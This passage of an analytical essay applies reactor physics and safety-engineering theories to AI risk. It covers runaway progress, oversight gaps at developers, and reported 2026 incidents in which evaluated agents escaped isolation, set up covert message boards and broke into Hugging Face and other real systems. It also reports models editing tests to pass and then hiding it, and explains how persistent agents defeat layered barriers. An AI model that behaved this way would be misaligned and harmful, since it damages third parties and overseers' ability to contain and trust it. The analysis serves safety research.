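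Even the first point might be hard to notice. Fermi could see that the neutron count no longer levelled off, but in Burtsev's model, research that has just passed the threshold speeds up so slightly at first that it looks like ordinary progress. Rapid progress doesn't prove a runaway either, because a company can get it by buying more chips. Burtsev recommends measuring the strength of the loop and the growing difficulty of research over several cycles. Cunningham and colleagues likewise want their condition tracked over time to project when it might cross 1, as a physicist can plot how a growing pile approaches k = 1.

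A company that measured only its own r could miss the point at which the combined r of several companies passes 1. Suppose two laboratories each have an r of 0.6 from their own work, and each advance at one also yields half an advance at the other through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Their combined r is 1.1, so progress is self-sustaining across the pair, although neither laboratory could sustain it alone.

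Burtsev also shows why a runaway might end. As the best ideas within one approach run out, further progress gets harder and the reproduction number falls back below 1. A new approach could raise the number again, and a runaway could cause harm before the ideas run out.

On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, a character called Salviati argues that people should worry more when leading scientists warn that a mysterious warm heap of bricks could explode lethally and cannot calculate when the explosion would start. He is answering Simplicio, who says he would stop adding bricks if scientists agreed on the danger point, but sees no reason to worry because they do not. Soares makes a similar point about intelligence. Chimpanzee and human brains are much alike, yet only humans went to the Moon, so there seem to be cliffs, and nobody knows where they are. He says people would need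 positive knowledge to be confident that they have plenty of time.

Salviati is right that ignorance should not reassure us. But believing that the next few bricks will be fatal also requires knowledge, which Soares does not claim to have. He told Clearer Thinking that he could tell stories with less than two years left and stories with twelve. This uncertainty is not evidence that the margin is small, but if the stakes are as high as he thinks, it is a good reason to take smaller steps and measure more between them.

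### How much less is understood

The claim about understanding is the easiest of the four to defend. Soares gives examples of developers who could not find and change the part of a model that caused a problem. He says OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to stop flattering its users so much, but this largely failed. When Elon Musk thought his company's chatbot Grok was too "woke", retraining led it to call itself "MechaHitler". Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by editing the tests. When a user objected, it apologised and then did it again in a way that was harder to spot.

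Like complications in a reactor, these are side effects that the designers did not plan, but developers noticed all three. Soares is more worried about side effects that appear only in more capable models, just as designers learned that lithium-7 was not inert only when they detonated a real hydrogen bomb. He compares testing an AI to letting a would-be dictator run a village for a week. A good man and a patient tyrant would both behave well, so nobody could tell them apart by the result. This is a sound reason not to treat good behaviour as proof of good intentions. But it also means that his theory gains support from bad behaviour and loses hardly any from good behaviour.

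Cunningham and colleagues note that capability has risen in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of computing power, over many orders of magnitude. Developers can therefore predict roughly how well their next model will score. But unlike Fermi, who could predict both the strength of his reaction and its behaviour, they can't predict what the model will do when a user objects to its cheating.

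Fast control might also make up for poor understanding. A commenter quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of tokamaks, machines that hold superhot gas in magnetic fields for fusion research. The gas is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, yet simple controllers contain it because they react so fast. The commenter concludes that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another. So Fermi's level of understanding is not always necessary. But a tokamak's controller uses instruments to measure the gas and magnets to push it back. To control an AI this way, developers would need a reliable reading of what it was about to do, which they don't have.

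### Objections and replies

Several reviewers doubt that the historical comparisons are strong evidence. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, writes that the book is full of "examples that don't quite make sense" and premises it does not fully explain. According to Transformer, the book makes too many unjustified assumptions and includes too little of the growing experimental evidence on AI. Kroll and colleagues reject treating AI as a disaster in itself.

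On the podcast, a listener raised a version of this complaint, wanting the kind of data and models that climate scientists have. Soares replied that "reality is not always fair in the problems it hands people", and that those rushing to build smarter machines should have to show that it will go well. That is a reasonable position on who should bear the burden of proof, but it doesn't make the reactor better evidence. A reactor shows that a process with these four features can be dangerous, and people still have to look at AI itself to find out whether it has them.

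Another objection is that capability rises gradually, so people will see trouble coming. The AI researcher Paul Christiano is the best-known defender of the view that progress is continuous. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten replies that people can always find a smooth trend afterwards. The strength of Go programs may have risen smoothly inside DeepMind between 2014 and 2018, but the results looked like sudden jumps to everyone else. Soares says his argument doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving at a single moment. Humans also took time to build a civilisation, but they did it extremely fast compared with everything that came before.

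Both sides can be right about the curve, because a smooth change can still have a sudden effect. In a reactor, a smooth increase in k of less than 1 per cent can shorten the time for a tenfold rise from minutes to about a second. The important question is how much time people have between the first clear sign and the harm. On the present figures, with research cycles of months and an r below 1, they would have much longer than Hilberry had with his axe. But they would also need much longer, because no single person can stop AI development with a single action.

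The last objection is that developers can pause and correct a model that goes wrong. The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, asked why people could not just unplug it. Soares replied that people could install off switches in every data centre, which would make the world safer, but have not done so. He added that a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it had copied itself elsewhere. His institute had also looked for simple mathematical models of an AI that would let people correct its goals, but the proposed solutions kept failing.

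Only the first of these replies concerns a runaway. The others assume an AI that works against its operators, and such an AI would be dangerous at any rate of progress. Pausing should work well against acceleration alone, because training runs need large data centres that people have to keep supplied with electricity.

The harder problem is that AI has several developers. Fermi had only one pile, and the reaction stopped when he ordered the control rod inserted. The Next Web reports Anthropic's view that one laboratory pausing alone would only change which company leads. Anthropic therefore wants a way for leading laboratories in several countries to slow down or pause together, and a way to verify that they all have.

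## Control and organisational theories applied to companies that build AI

Several laboratories can pause together only if each can stop its own systems in time. That ability already matters in everyday work, because companies let AI coding agents change their software for building and testing AI. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement with methods from older industries in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They count control as lost when people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

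### An imaginary developer

Carlucci and colleagues wanted to know whether serious dangers remain when an AI developer takes safety precautions. They imagined a company based only on public documents, including safety policies and risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and laws in California and the European Union. In this company, automated monitors watch the AI agents, people review code before it enters shared systems, and employees can report worrying behaviour.

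They decided against calculating probabilities because there is no agreed list of the steps by which a company would lose control of its AI, and no past catastrophes to count. They used three other methods instead. The least familiar is Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which is related to Leveson's STPA. The analyst takes a written description of how an organisation is meant to work and checks whether each duty is assigned to someone who gets feedback. The other two methods were STPA and Hollnagel's FRAM, which is used to look for dangerous combinations of ordinary variations in work.

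### Duties without a named holder

The STECA model of the developer has 21 rows, each recording who controls what, by which action, and how they learn the result. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 places where the public description was incomplete or inconsistent. The companies describe their technical safeguards in some detail but say much less about who looks after them.

No one is named as responsible for four duties: keeping the rules on what an AI may access up to date, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls, and reporting safety incidents to the regulator. California law requires the risk assessment and the incident reports. A company must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, so it needs to decide beforehand who will do it.

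The documents also leave out who sets the rules that the technical safeguards enforce. For example, they describe a mechanism that blocks forbidden commands, but not who decides which commands to forbid. Reviewers look at one change at a time, so they may not notice the combined effect of many small exceptions. Even careful review of each change gives little protection if nobody reviews which exceptions are still in force.

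Carlucci and colleagues also report that the developer has a named person who can widen the use of a model but nobody with matching power to narrow it. An executive safety officer may approve temporary internal use before a full audit is complete. The gap looks smaller in their own table, where the same officer can restrict deployment when deciding how far to scale up. However, the documents don't name anyone who can pause or restrict a model already in use. This is still a serious gap because that decision is the most likely to be urgent.

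Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may well have filled these posts without saying so publicly. The finding therefore concerns only what outsiders can verify. A company could easily close much of the gap by publishing who holds each duty.

### Stop orders that come too late

Even when a responsibility has a named holder, that holder may act too late. In the STPA analysis, a safety team can stop an agent, but the order may arrive after the agent has caused harm. The team may receive the warning late or lose time getting a decision through the company's procedures. Even a prompt order may not undo the damage if automated systems have already started using the agent's code.

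The imaginary developer's monitors examine most sessions only after they end, and a person looks at a flagged case about 30 minutes later. If an agent works for six hours and makes a harmful change at the end of the first hour, nobody sees it for another five and a half hours. Cutting the wait for human review from 30 minutes to five would save only 25 minutes, whereas with half-hour sessions somebody could see any harmful change within an hour. For its most autonomous agents, the developer also has an automatic check that can block individual actions before they happen, but only those it classifies as dangerous.

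People can also see a danger in time but put off acting. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a research agent inside an AI company, as described in a published sketch of how a company might argue that such an agent was safe. In one scenario, the safeguards team detects the agent trying to send secret code outside the company but leaves it running because the company is under pressure to finish important research. The team believes closer monitoring will be enough, and it lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. The agent then succeeds in sending the code. A faster monitor would not have helped, because the team delayed acting after it had detected the attempt.

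*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) examines a simpler and more general case, in which people supervise a system that contains AI. The paper uses this case to compile a table of possible causes of loss of control that other analysts can work through. One is that the controller depends on the AI too heavily to switch it off. Another is that the controller is slower than the AI and so has to predict its actions instead of reacting to them, although predictions about a complex AI may be poor.

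They tried out the table on an invented intelligence agency that uses an AI to look for bomb plots in chat messages. When plotters start using new code words, the staff have to decide on an update, test it, get approval and install it. The AI misses threats until the update is installed, even if every step goes to plan.

| | Mylius | Barrett and colleagues | Carlucci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
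| System | A research agent, from a published sketch | Any AI system with human supervisors | A developer with coding agents, from public documents |
| Method | STPA | A table of causes based on STPA | STECA, STPA and FRAM |
| Main loss considered | Theft of secret code | Depends on the system; a bombing in the example | Control of the company's code and infrastructure |
| Result on timing and responsibility | Commercial pressure delays a shutdown | The controller is too slow, or too dependent to act | Orders come too late, and some duties have no named holder |

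The three studies agree that delay is dangerous, but they are not independent. Fillingham is an author of two of them, and both teams thank Mylius for advice or comments. None of the studies had a team analyse the same system with a company's usual methods for comparison. Mylius does not claim that only STPA would have found his scenarios, and he notes that the sketch he started from was never meant to be complete.

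He proposes a better test, in which one or two people at an AI company would apply STPA to a real system with help from the engineers who run it. They would compare the dangers they found with those the company already knew about, and record what the work cost. He points to a trial at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in its services. According to the report on the trial, doing the work earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, one of the report's two authors was Leveson's collaborator John Thomas. It is also easier to match defects to past incidents than to find them beforehand.

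### Four ways for safeguards to weaken

STPA is good at finding gaps in a design. Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to examine how a sound design could weaken while everyone did their jobs as normal, and describe four patterns.

In the pattern called correlated drift, the safeguards lose margin together. The same part of the company sets the agents' permissions, the rules for code review and the thresholds for alarms. Over time, staff grant exceptions and delete alarm rules that have never caught anything. Each step is reasonable, but they all come from the same wish to save time and avoid false alarms. Rasmussen describes similar pressures moving work towards the edge of safe operation.

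Suppose a developer has four safeguards that each miss one problem in ten, independently of one another. All four miss the same problem one time in 10,000. If each gradually weakens until it misses one problem in five, all four miss the same problem one time in 625, which is sixteen times as often. An inspector who checked only one safeguard would find that its miss rate had only doubled.

Speed makes the drift worse because agents can produce more code without the company hiring more reviewers. If reviewers have 20 minutes for each change and the number of changes quadruples, their time for each change falls to five minutes.

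A model upgrade can remove the margin in a single step. The company set its monitors and limits for the old model, and from the first day the new one may be more capable or behave differently. The changed catalyst at Moerdijk was the same kind of complication. Carlucci and colleagues say that a developer in this position should either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can handle. The power to use a model before a full audit makes a gap between the model and its safeguards more likely, and the gap could last longer if nobody has clear authority to withdraw the model.

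The next pattern is a feedback loop. An agent reads the company's existing code, tests and documentation to decide how to do its next task, then adds to them. Before long, reviewers and automated tests are checking AI-written code against standards that AI partly wrote, and any bad habit the agent has may come to look normal.

Suppose people wrote all of a company's existing code. Each month the company replaces a tenth of the code, and agents write 80 per cent of the replacement. After a year, agents have written 57 per cent of the code, and their share eventually levels off at 80 per cent. The number of mistakes could grow ever faster, but only if each mistake that gets through leads on average to more than one further mistake. If each leads on average to half a further mistake, the total only doubles. Carlucci and colleagues do not estimate this number, so their work doesn't show whether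 the loop is a nuisance or a serious danger.

The last pattern is a hidden connection between the agent and the person who checks its work. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code tends to check whether the two match, instead of asking what else the code might do. Carlucci and colleagues stress that this can happen to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. One mistaken explanation can therefore defeat two seemingly separate barriers, the agent and the reviewer, which makes it a common-cause failure. A company could measure the effect by putting known mistakes into some changes and letting half the reviewers see the code before the explanation.

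Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they cannot say whether any of these patterns is occurring, or how severely. They do report dropping two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the developer's safeguards and the other because it turned out to be ordinary software maintenance. They deserve credit for reporting this, because FRAM makes it easy to produce plausible accounts that are hard to disprove.

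They also write that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They used language models to suggest some of the patterns and to draft about 250 STPA scenarios, which another language model sorted into about 30 types. They warn that this may have skewed what they considered. They do not rank the dangers because they had no basis for saying which were more likely or worse.

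Companies could collect the figures that would settle much of this: the time from an alarm to an intervention, the number of changes per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Carlucci and colleagues want companies to publish summaries and give the details to an auditor in confidence, because the full figures could help an attacker.

### When an agent works against its safeguards

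FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. None of the four patterns requires an AI with hidden aims, so a company should take them seriously even if it thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about such an AI. But Carlucci and colleagues admit that the assumption fails if an agent adapts its behaviour to avoid its safeguards. The calculation with four safeguards would fail too, because it treats problems as random, and an agent that wanted to avoid detection would not misbehave at random.

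Barrett and colleagues' analysis includes an AI that pursues its own goals. In Leveson's terms, the people in charge then have a wrong process model, perhaps because the AI behaved well during testing. An analyst can therefore list this danger in an STPA table, next to a slow approval procedure or a missing rule. But listing it does not help anyone detect such an AI or estimate how likely one is.

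Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their approach works for AI much more capable than people. They suggest that it could be useful even if nobody can control such an AI, because designers who tried and failed to draw a workable control structure would learn that they should not build the system. Perrow reached a similar conclusion about some technologies by different reasoning. Barrett and colleagues also leave out groups of interacting AI agents and AI that improves itself, so their table does not cover the runaway self-improvement that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

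### People and AI as one organisation

Researchers who study high reliability start from people rather than control loops. Dietterich (2018) applied their findings to AI in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. He argued that where a mistake could be catastrophic, the people and the AI must together form a high reliability organisation. He said the AI should watch for near misses, combine several different models so that one model's error does not decide the outcome, and refer problems it can't handle to the right person.

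Dietterich also thought that nobody should use AI where the organisation around it has no chance of being reliable. His example was face recognition. At 15 public events, the system used by South Wales Police found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in eleven was right. Dietterich thought a police force could still use such a system reliably if staff checked every alarm. But if the system ran on an officer's body camera, even with the same error rate, an alarm might go off while the officer was facing someone believed to be armed and had no time to check it.

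One habit Dietterich borrowed is letting anyone raise an alarm and halt operations, as the lowest-ranking sailor can on an aircraft carrier. At the developer that Carlucci and colleagues describe, any employee can report a concern. But the public documents don't explain how that employee gets an answer, and they don't name anyone who can pause a model in use.

It should be easier to give people this power over a coding agent than over an airliner's landing, because stopping an agent loses some working time but usually endangers nobody. That would change if the company came to depend on the agent to keep other systems running, a hazard that Carlucci and colleagues also list.

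Dietterich went further and proposed that the AI watch the human team for overconfidence and complacency, and stop the work if it found them. An AI could react faster than a manager, but it would be one more safeguard that could fail. Carlucci and colleagues note that an AI monitor may share blind spots with the agent it watches, a problem that Dietterich's mixture of different models would only partly solve. His paper is a short statement of principles that he did not test.

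### Learning or drift

An organisation with good people and thorough procedures can still gradually become unsafe, as NASA did before the *Challenger* disaster. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies face the same risk, however capable their systems turn out to be. Drawing on Vaughan and others, they name four mechanisms and illustrate them with *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX.

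The 737 MAX is the most important case for the argument about outside control. Boeing added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Two airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after the sensor gave false readings and the pilots could not overcome the software. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on behalf of the American regulator. The regulator's managers had also overruled some of its engineers.

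Each mechanism has some evidence behind it in AI, but the evidence usually has another possible explanation:

| Mechanism | Earlier case | Evidence about AI companies | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | *Challenger*'s engineers had to prove the launch unsafe | Companies compete, and safety tests can delay a release | Airlines compete too, and flying became safer |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttles had returned safely with damaged rings | Each release without a disaster makes the next easier to approve | A good record is real evidence if the next model resembles the last |
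| Structural secrecy, in which the division of work keeps warnings from those who could act | Warnings did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island | Safety researchers have resigned, saying that products came first | People who resign in public may not be typical |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing's staff did the regulator's work | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety tests | Outside oversight of AI was never strong, so it may not have eroded |

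Barkett and colleagues offer thin evidence for their claim that at AI companies, as at NASA, those who urge caution now have to prove their case. They mostly cite theoretical arguments about AI races, not observations of how companies make decisions. They also cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. The incident shows that containment failed, but not that people had come to accept such failures.

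Three Mile Island also only partly fits their account. They blame a culture of informal workarounds, but the operators cut back water injection because they were following their training.

Normalisation of deviance is also harder to identify in AI companies. Vaughan could say that NASA had deviated because the design allowed no damage to the O-rings. AI has no comparably mature standard, and Barkett and colleagues worry that whatever companies do will become the standard. If so, nobody can measure how far a company has strayed from it. An outsider can still compare a company's conduct with its earlier promises, as one could with the Norwegian railways' policy on train control.

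Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", and that the same resignations and policy changes could come from companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They add that people in AI are much more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were, though they doubt that awareness is enough while the pressures stay the same.

Most of their remedies would shift the burden of proof back. A release would move to its next stage only with positive evidence of safety, and whoever could halt it would not report to the managers trying to ship it. The company would have to answer every safety objection in writing. Carlucci and colleagues found similar measures missing from the public documents, though they started from the design of the controls rather than the history of disasters.

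They also propose a way to tell learning from drift. Researchers would compare successive versions of each company's safety policy and record whether each change made it stricter or looser. If the company is learning, the changes should follow new information about safety. If it is drifting, the rules should loosen over time, and the changes should follow moves by competitors.

Timing alone will not show whether rival releases lead companies to loosen their policies, because competitors release models so often. If rival releases came at random, once every two weeks on average, 63 per cent of policy changes would fall within two weeks after a release by chance. Researchers would have to show that loosening follows releases more often than that, and more often than tightening does. It would be a clearer sign of drift if a company raised a danger threshold just after its own tests showed a model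 approaching it.

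## Normal accident theory applied to AI agents, and the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Several researchers had already used Perrow's two criteria, complexity and tight coupling, to predict that AI would produce system accidents.

### Predictions from 2018 to 2025

Matthijs Maas published a paper on regulating "normal AI accidents" in 2018. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Viewpoint*, cite it among other works for the warning that companies racing to deploy AI may neglect testing. Perrow had made a similar point about pressure to produce. In the incidents of 2026, however, the companies' tests of their models caused the harm.

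*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) combines normal accident theory with high reliability theory. It recommends examining a system's properties, such as its complexity and coupling, instead of looking for the root cause of each accident. One of its examples comes from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers began to use controllers that adjusted themselves to the machine they ran. Such a controller could run steadily for a long time, suddenly start to oscillate, and then settle down. While it ran steadily, it received too little information to keep its settings right, so they drifted. The oscillation supplied the missing information. Simple fixed controllers had not behaved this way, and designers could not see the problem until the controller was running a real plant.

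Williams and Yampolskiy also reviewed 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures. Only eight involved malice, and the AI itself could be seen as the malicious party in only two of them. These two involved a video game program that exploited a bug to overpower human players and a set of Wikipedia bots that made competing edits. Williams and Yampolskiy wrote that the harm AI could do was "limited to power that we put directly in their control". That was a reasonable description in 2021, but in 2026 agents at OpenAI gained access that nobody had given them.

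Bianchi and colleagues judged AI to be complex but not yet tightly coupled. Older translation programs worked in separate steps, and developers could check the result of each, whereas a newer program is a single neural network without these checkpoints. Few systems at the time passed one model's output straight to another, though Bianchi and colleagues expected this to become common. They suggested that a self-driving car with a language model should ask the driver to confirm each operation, to keep the coupling loose.

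They added two properties to Perrow's list, availability and incompleteness. Availability means that almost anyone can obtain an AI model, whereas few people can build a reactor. This increases the number of places where an accident can start, but it does not make failures within one system more likely to interact. Incompleteness means that a model has limited accuracy and may do badly on data unlike its training data. This blurs Perrow's distinction between component failures and system accidents. An engineer can check a valve against its specification to tell whether it has failed, but nobody has written a full specification for a language model, so people may disagree about whether a strange action is a failure.

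Bianchi and colleagues also pointed out that a faster system makes more errors in the same time, even if its error rate per action is no worse than a person's. Suppose a person and an agent each make one mistake in every thousand actions. A person who takes 100 actions a day makes a mistake about every ten days. An agent that takes 20,000 actions a day makes 20 mistakes a day, or one every 72 minutes.

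Their judgement about coupling is out of date for some uses of AI. A chatbot is still loosely coupled if a person reads its answer and can ignore it. An agent that runs commands for hours without asking is more tightly coupled, because its mistakes take effect before anyone reads them. AI's place on Perrow's chart therefore depends on how it is used.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) classifies the risks that might arise when many AI agents interact. It draws on earlier studies and two scenarios constructed for the paper, one about a smart electricity grid and one about social welfare. In the grid scenario, one risk is that trading agents behave like a herd and make the market volatile.

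Similar agents can be tightly coupled even if they never communicate. Suppose 1,000 homes each have a battery that draws 5 kilowatts and an agent that starts charging it when the price of electricity falls below a threshold. Demand rises gradually as the price falls if the agents choose different thresholds, but it jumps by 5 megawatts at once if they all run the same model and choose the same threshold. The shared model is then a common cause of all 1,000 decisions to charge.

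Darius and colleagues also considered a constructed scenario in which agents develop ways of communicating with one another. Such a scenario can show that this is possible, but not how often it will happen. Less than five months after they published the study, agents at OpenAI began leaving messages for one another.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation called ExploitGym. The evaluation tests whether a model can attack a program through a specified weakness. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards to find out what the models could do, and relied on isolation to contain them.

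The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another. They could fetch software packages from an internal store, which OpenAI provided partly so that they would not need public sources. According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in May, when an agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents then began leaving notes too, using the store as a message board.

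| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store, and an internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the message board, but on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents brings the store down, and responders discover that agents have gained administrator powers over it |
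| 7 July | Evaluations resume with a rebuilt store |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up new message boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about activity inside OpenAI's systems leads staff to stop the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

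The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days in total. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

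Many of these agents had tasks that could not be done. OpenAI says that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to join the board. Their persistence resembles the retries that keep a cloud service overloaded, except that the agents tried something different each time.

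OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's report says that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR found that they already had a way to work out the expected answers. However, in their written reasoning, the agents predicted that an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained that way. METR concludes that they were mainly looking for clues about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers. In Leveson's terms, the agents had a wrong process model, and it led them to attack another company unnecessarily.

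In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI had not known it was hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The first claim is hard to sustain, because METR read about 1,300 transcripts and found that the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The employee may still be right that they were not trying to cause damage.

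### How fast it spread and how slowly people responded

Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were involved in the attack when another agent confirmed the method, and the share soon passed 90 per cent. The process was self-amplifying because each agent that joined could post tools and passwords that made the attack easier for the next.

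It also had a limit, because only agents that OpenAI had launched could join. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted, and after six hours 76 had, so growth was already slowing that first night. Many more joined when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR suspects that some outside process killed them but could not identify it. Much of the attack therefore ended before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, and apparently without anyone deciding to end it.

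Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events. If those events were spread evenly over 48 hours, one occurred about every ten seconds, which is too fast for anyone to have followed them as they happened.

OpenAI's alert on 19 July came eight days after the break-in began, and staff started stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. Responding to that alert within minutes would not have helped Hugging Face. The attack was too fast for people to supervise, but the events that led up to it were slow enough. Two weeks passed between the alert on 27 June and the break-in, which was plenty of time to keep the evaluation switched off.

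### An open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs searched, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April.

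The models had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional organisation's computers. According to their instructions, they were in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, meant that they did have access, and they treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise.

In the most serious incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In each run, its reasoning eventually identified the target as real, but that did not make it stop.

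In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these was a security company's scanner, which installed new packages to check them for malware. The package took the company's passwords, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. Like the plates in Fermi 1, the scanner was a safeguard that created a new way for harm to occur.

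In the last incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

The incidents at the two developers differ in most respects:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Component failure | Unknown security flaws in the package store | Test machines were connected to the internet by mistake |
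| Interaction | Impossible tasks, long running times and a shared store encouraged agents to cooperate | False instructions made real targets look fictional |
| Speed against human response | Thousands of actions in a weekend; the alert that stopped the evaluation came eight days after the break-in began | Nobody noticed the earliest runs for about three months |
| Spread among agents | About 700 agents joined through a message board | None reported between runs, though one package reached 15 systems |

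Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make a model act as its developers intend. A harness is the software through which a model acts. The open connection explains how all three incidents started, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on in four runs after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 behaved less than ideally in going as far as it did. Encouragingly, only the newest of the three models stopped, but the models faced different tasks, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from the difference in their behaviour.

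### Whether these were system accidents

The Hugging Face incident has much of the complexity Perrow described. One of his signs of complexity is a part that has several functions. The package store supplied software, kept agents away from public sources and, though nobody planned it, put them in contact with one another. When it failed, OpenAI lost the barriers that separated the agents from the internet and from each other.

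OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. This resembles the Soviet delegation's description of Chernobyl as an "extremely improbable combination", and it is open to a similar objection. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, OpenAI valued persistence in its models, and agents had been leaving messages since May. With tens of thousands of agents running at once, some were likely to meet all three conditions together, so Perrow would have called the result a normal accident.

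The evidence for tight coupling is weaker. A company can switch off an evaluation and lose only some time, whereas a reactor keeps producing heat while its operators think. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July without causing a bigger problem. It had the slack that Perrow thought tightly coupled systems lack, but it restarted the evaluations two days later. Hugging Face had much less slack, because its staff could not switch off OpenAI's agents.

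Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. Perrow could answer that warnings are clear only afterwards. That is a fair defence of the staff on 27 June, who may have been handling many other alerts. It is a weaker defence for 5 July, when responders knew that agents had taken control of a shared service. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the significance of the message board at the time, although responders had linked the earlier alert to it. Similarly, at Three Mile Island, the people who understood the danger had not reached those who needed to know about it.

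OpenAI now plans to specify who may pause or end an activity when a model misbehaves. Carlucci and colleagues had found no one with this authority named in AI developers' public documents. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If that is right, methods that were already available, or nearly so, could have prevented the accident, and it gives little support to the view that such accidents are unavoidable.

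Anthropic's incidents fit Perrow's theory less well. The resemblance between real and fictional targets was an unplanned interaction, but a simple check of the network before the tests would have prevented all three incidents.

### Accidents and agents that pursue ends

Perrow built his theory around valves that stick and operators who misread gauges. Unlike a stuck valve, an AI agent can look for another route when one is blocked. When OpenAI closed one route to the internet, its agents found another within two days of the rebuilt store going into service.

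This makes the usual way of multiplying safeguards' failure rates misleading. Two independent barriers that each stop 99 attempts in 100 let a random fault through once in 10,000 attempts, because it has to pass both at once. An agent that gets past the first barrier can keep its position and work on the second, so it needs on average about 100 attempts for each barrier, or 200 in all. If it then posts the method on a message board, the next agent may need only one attempt.

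OpenAI recommends independent controls because an attacker would have to get round all of them "simultaneously". The calculation shows that this is true only if defenders notice and undo the first breach before the agents get past the second barrier. Another barrier of the same strength would take the agents about 100 more attempts to get past, whereas detecting a breach quickly could send them back to the start.

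Even a reset may not remove everything the agents have gained. OpenAI erased the old message board when it rebuilt the store, but the model behind most of the attack had been trained while agents were using that board. OpenAI's later review found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that probing of the surroundings and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had both increased during a training run that contributed to the model. These findings are the best evidence that the incident was a failure of alignment. OpenAI's public summary describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

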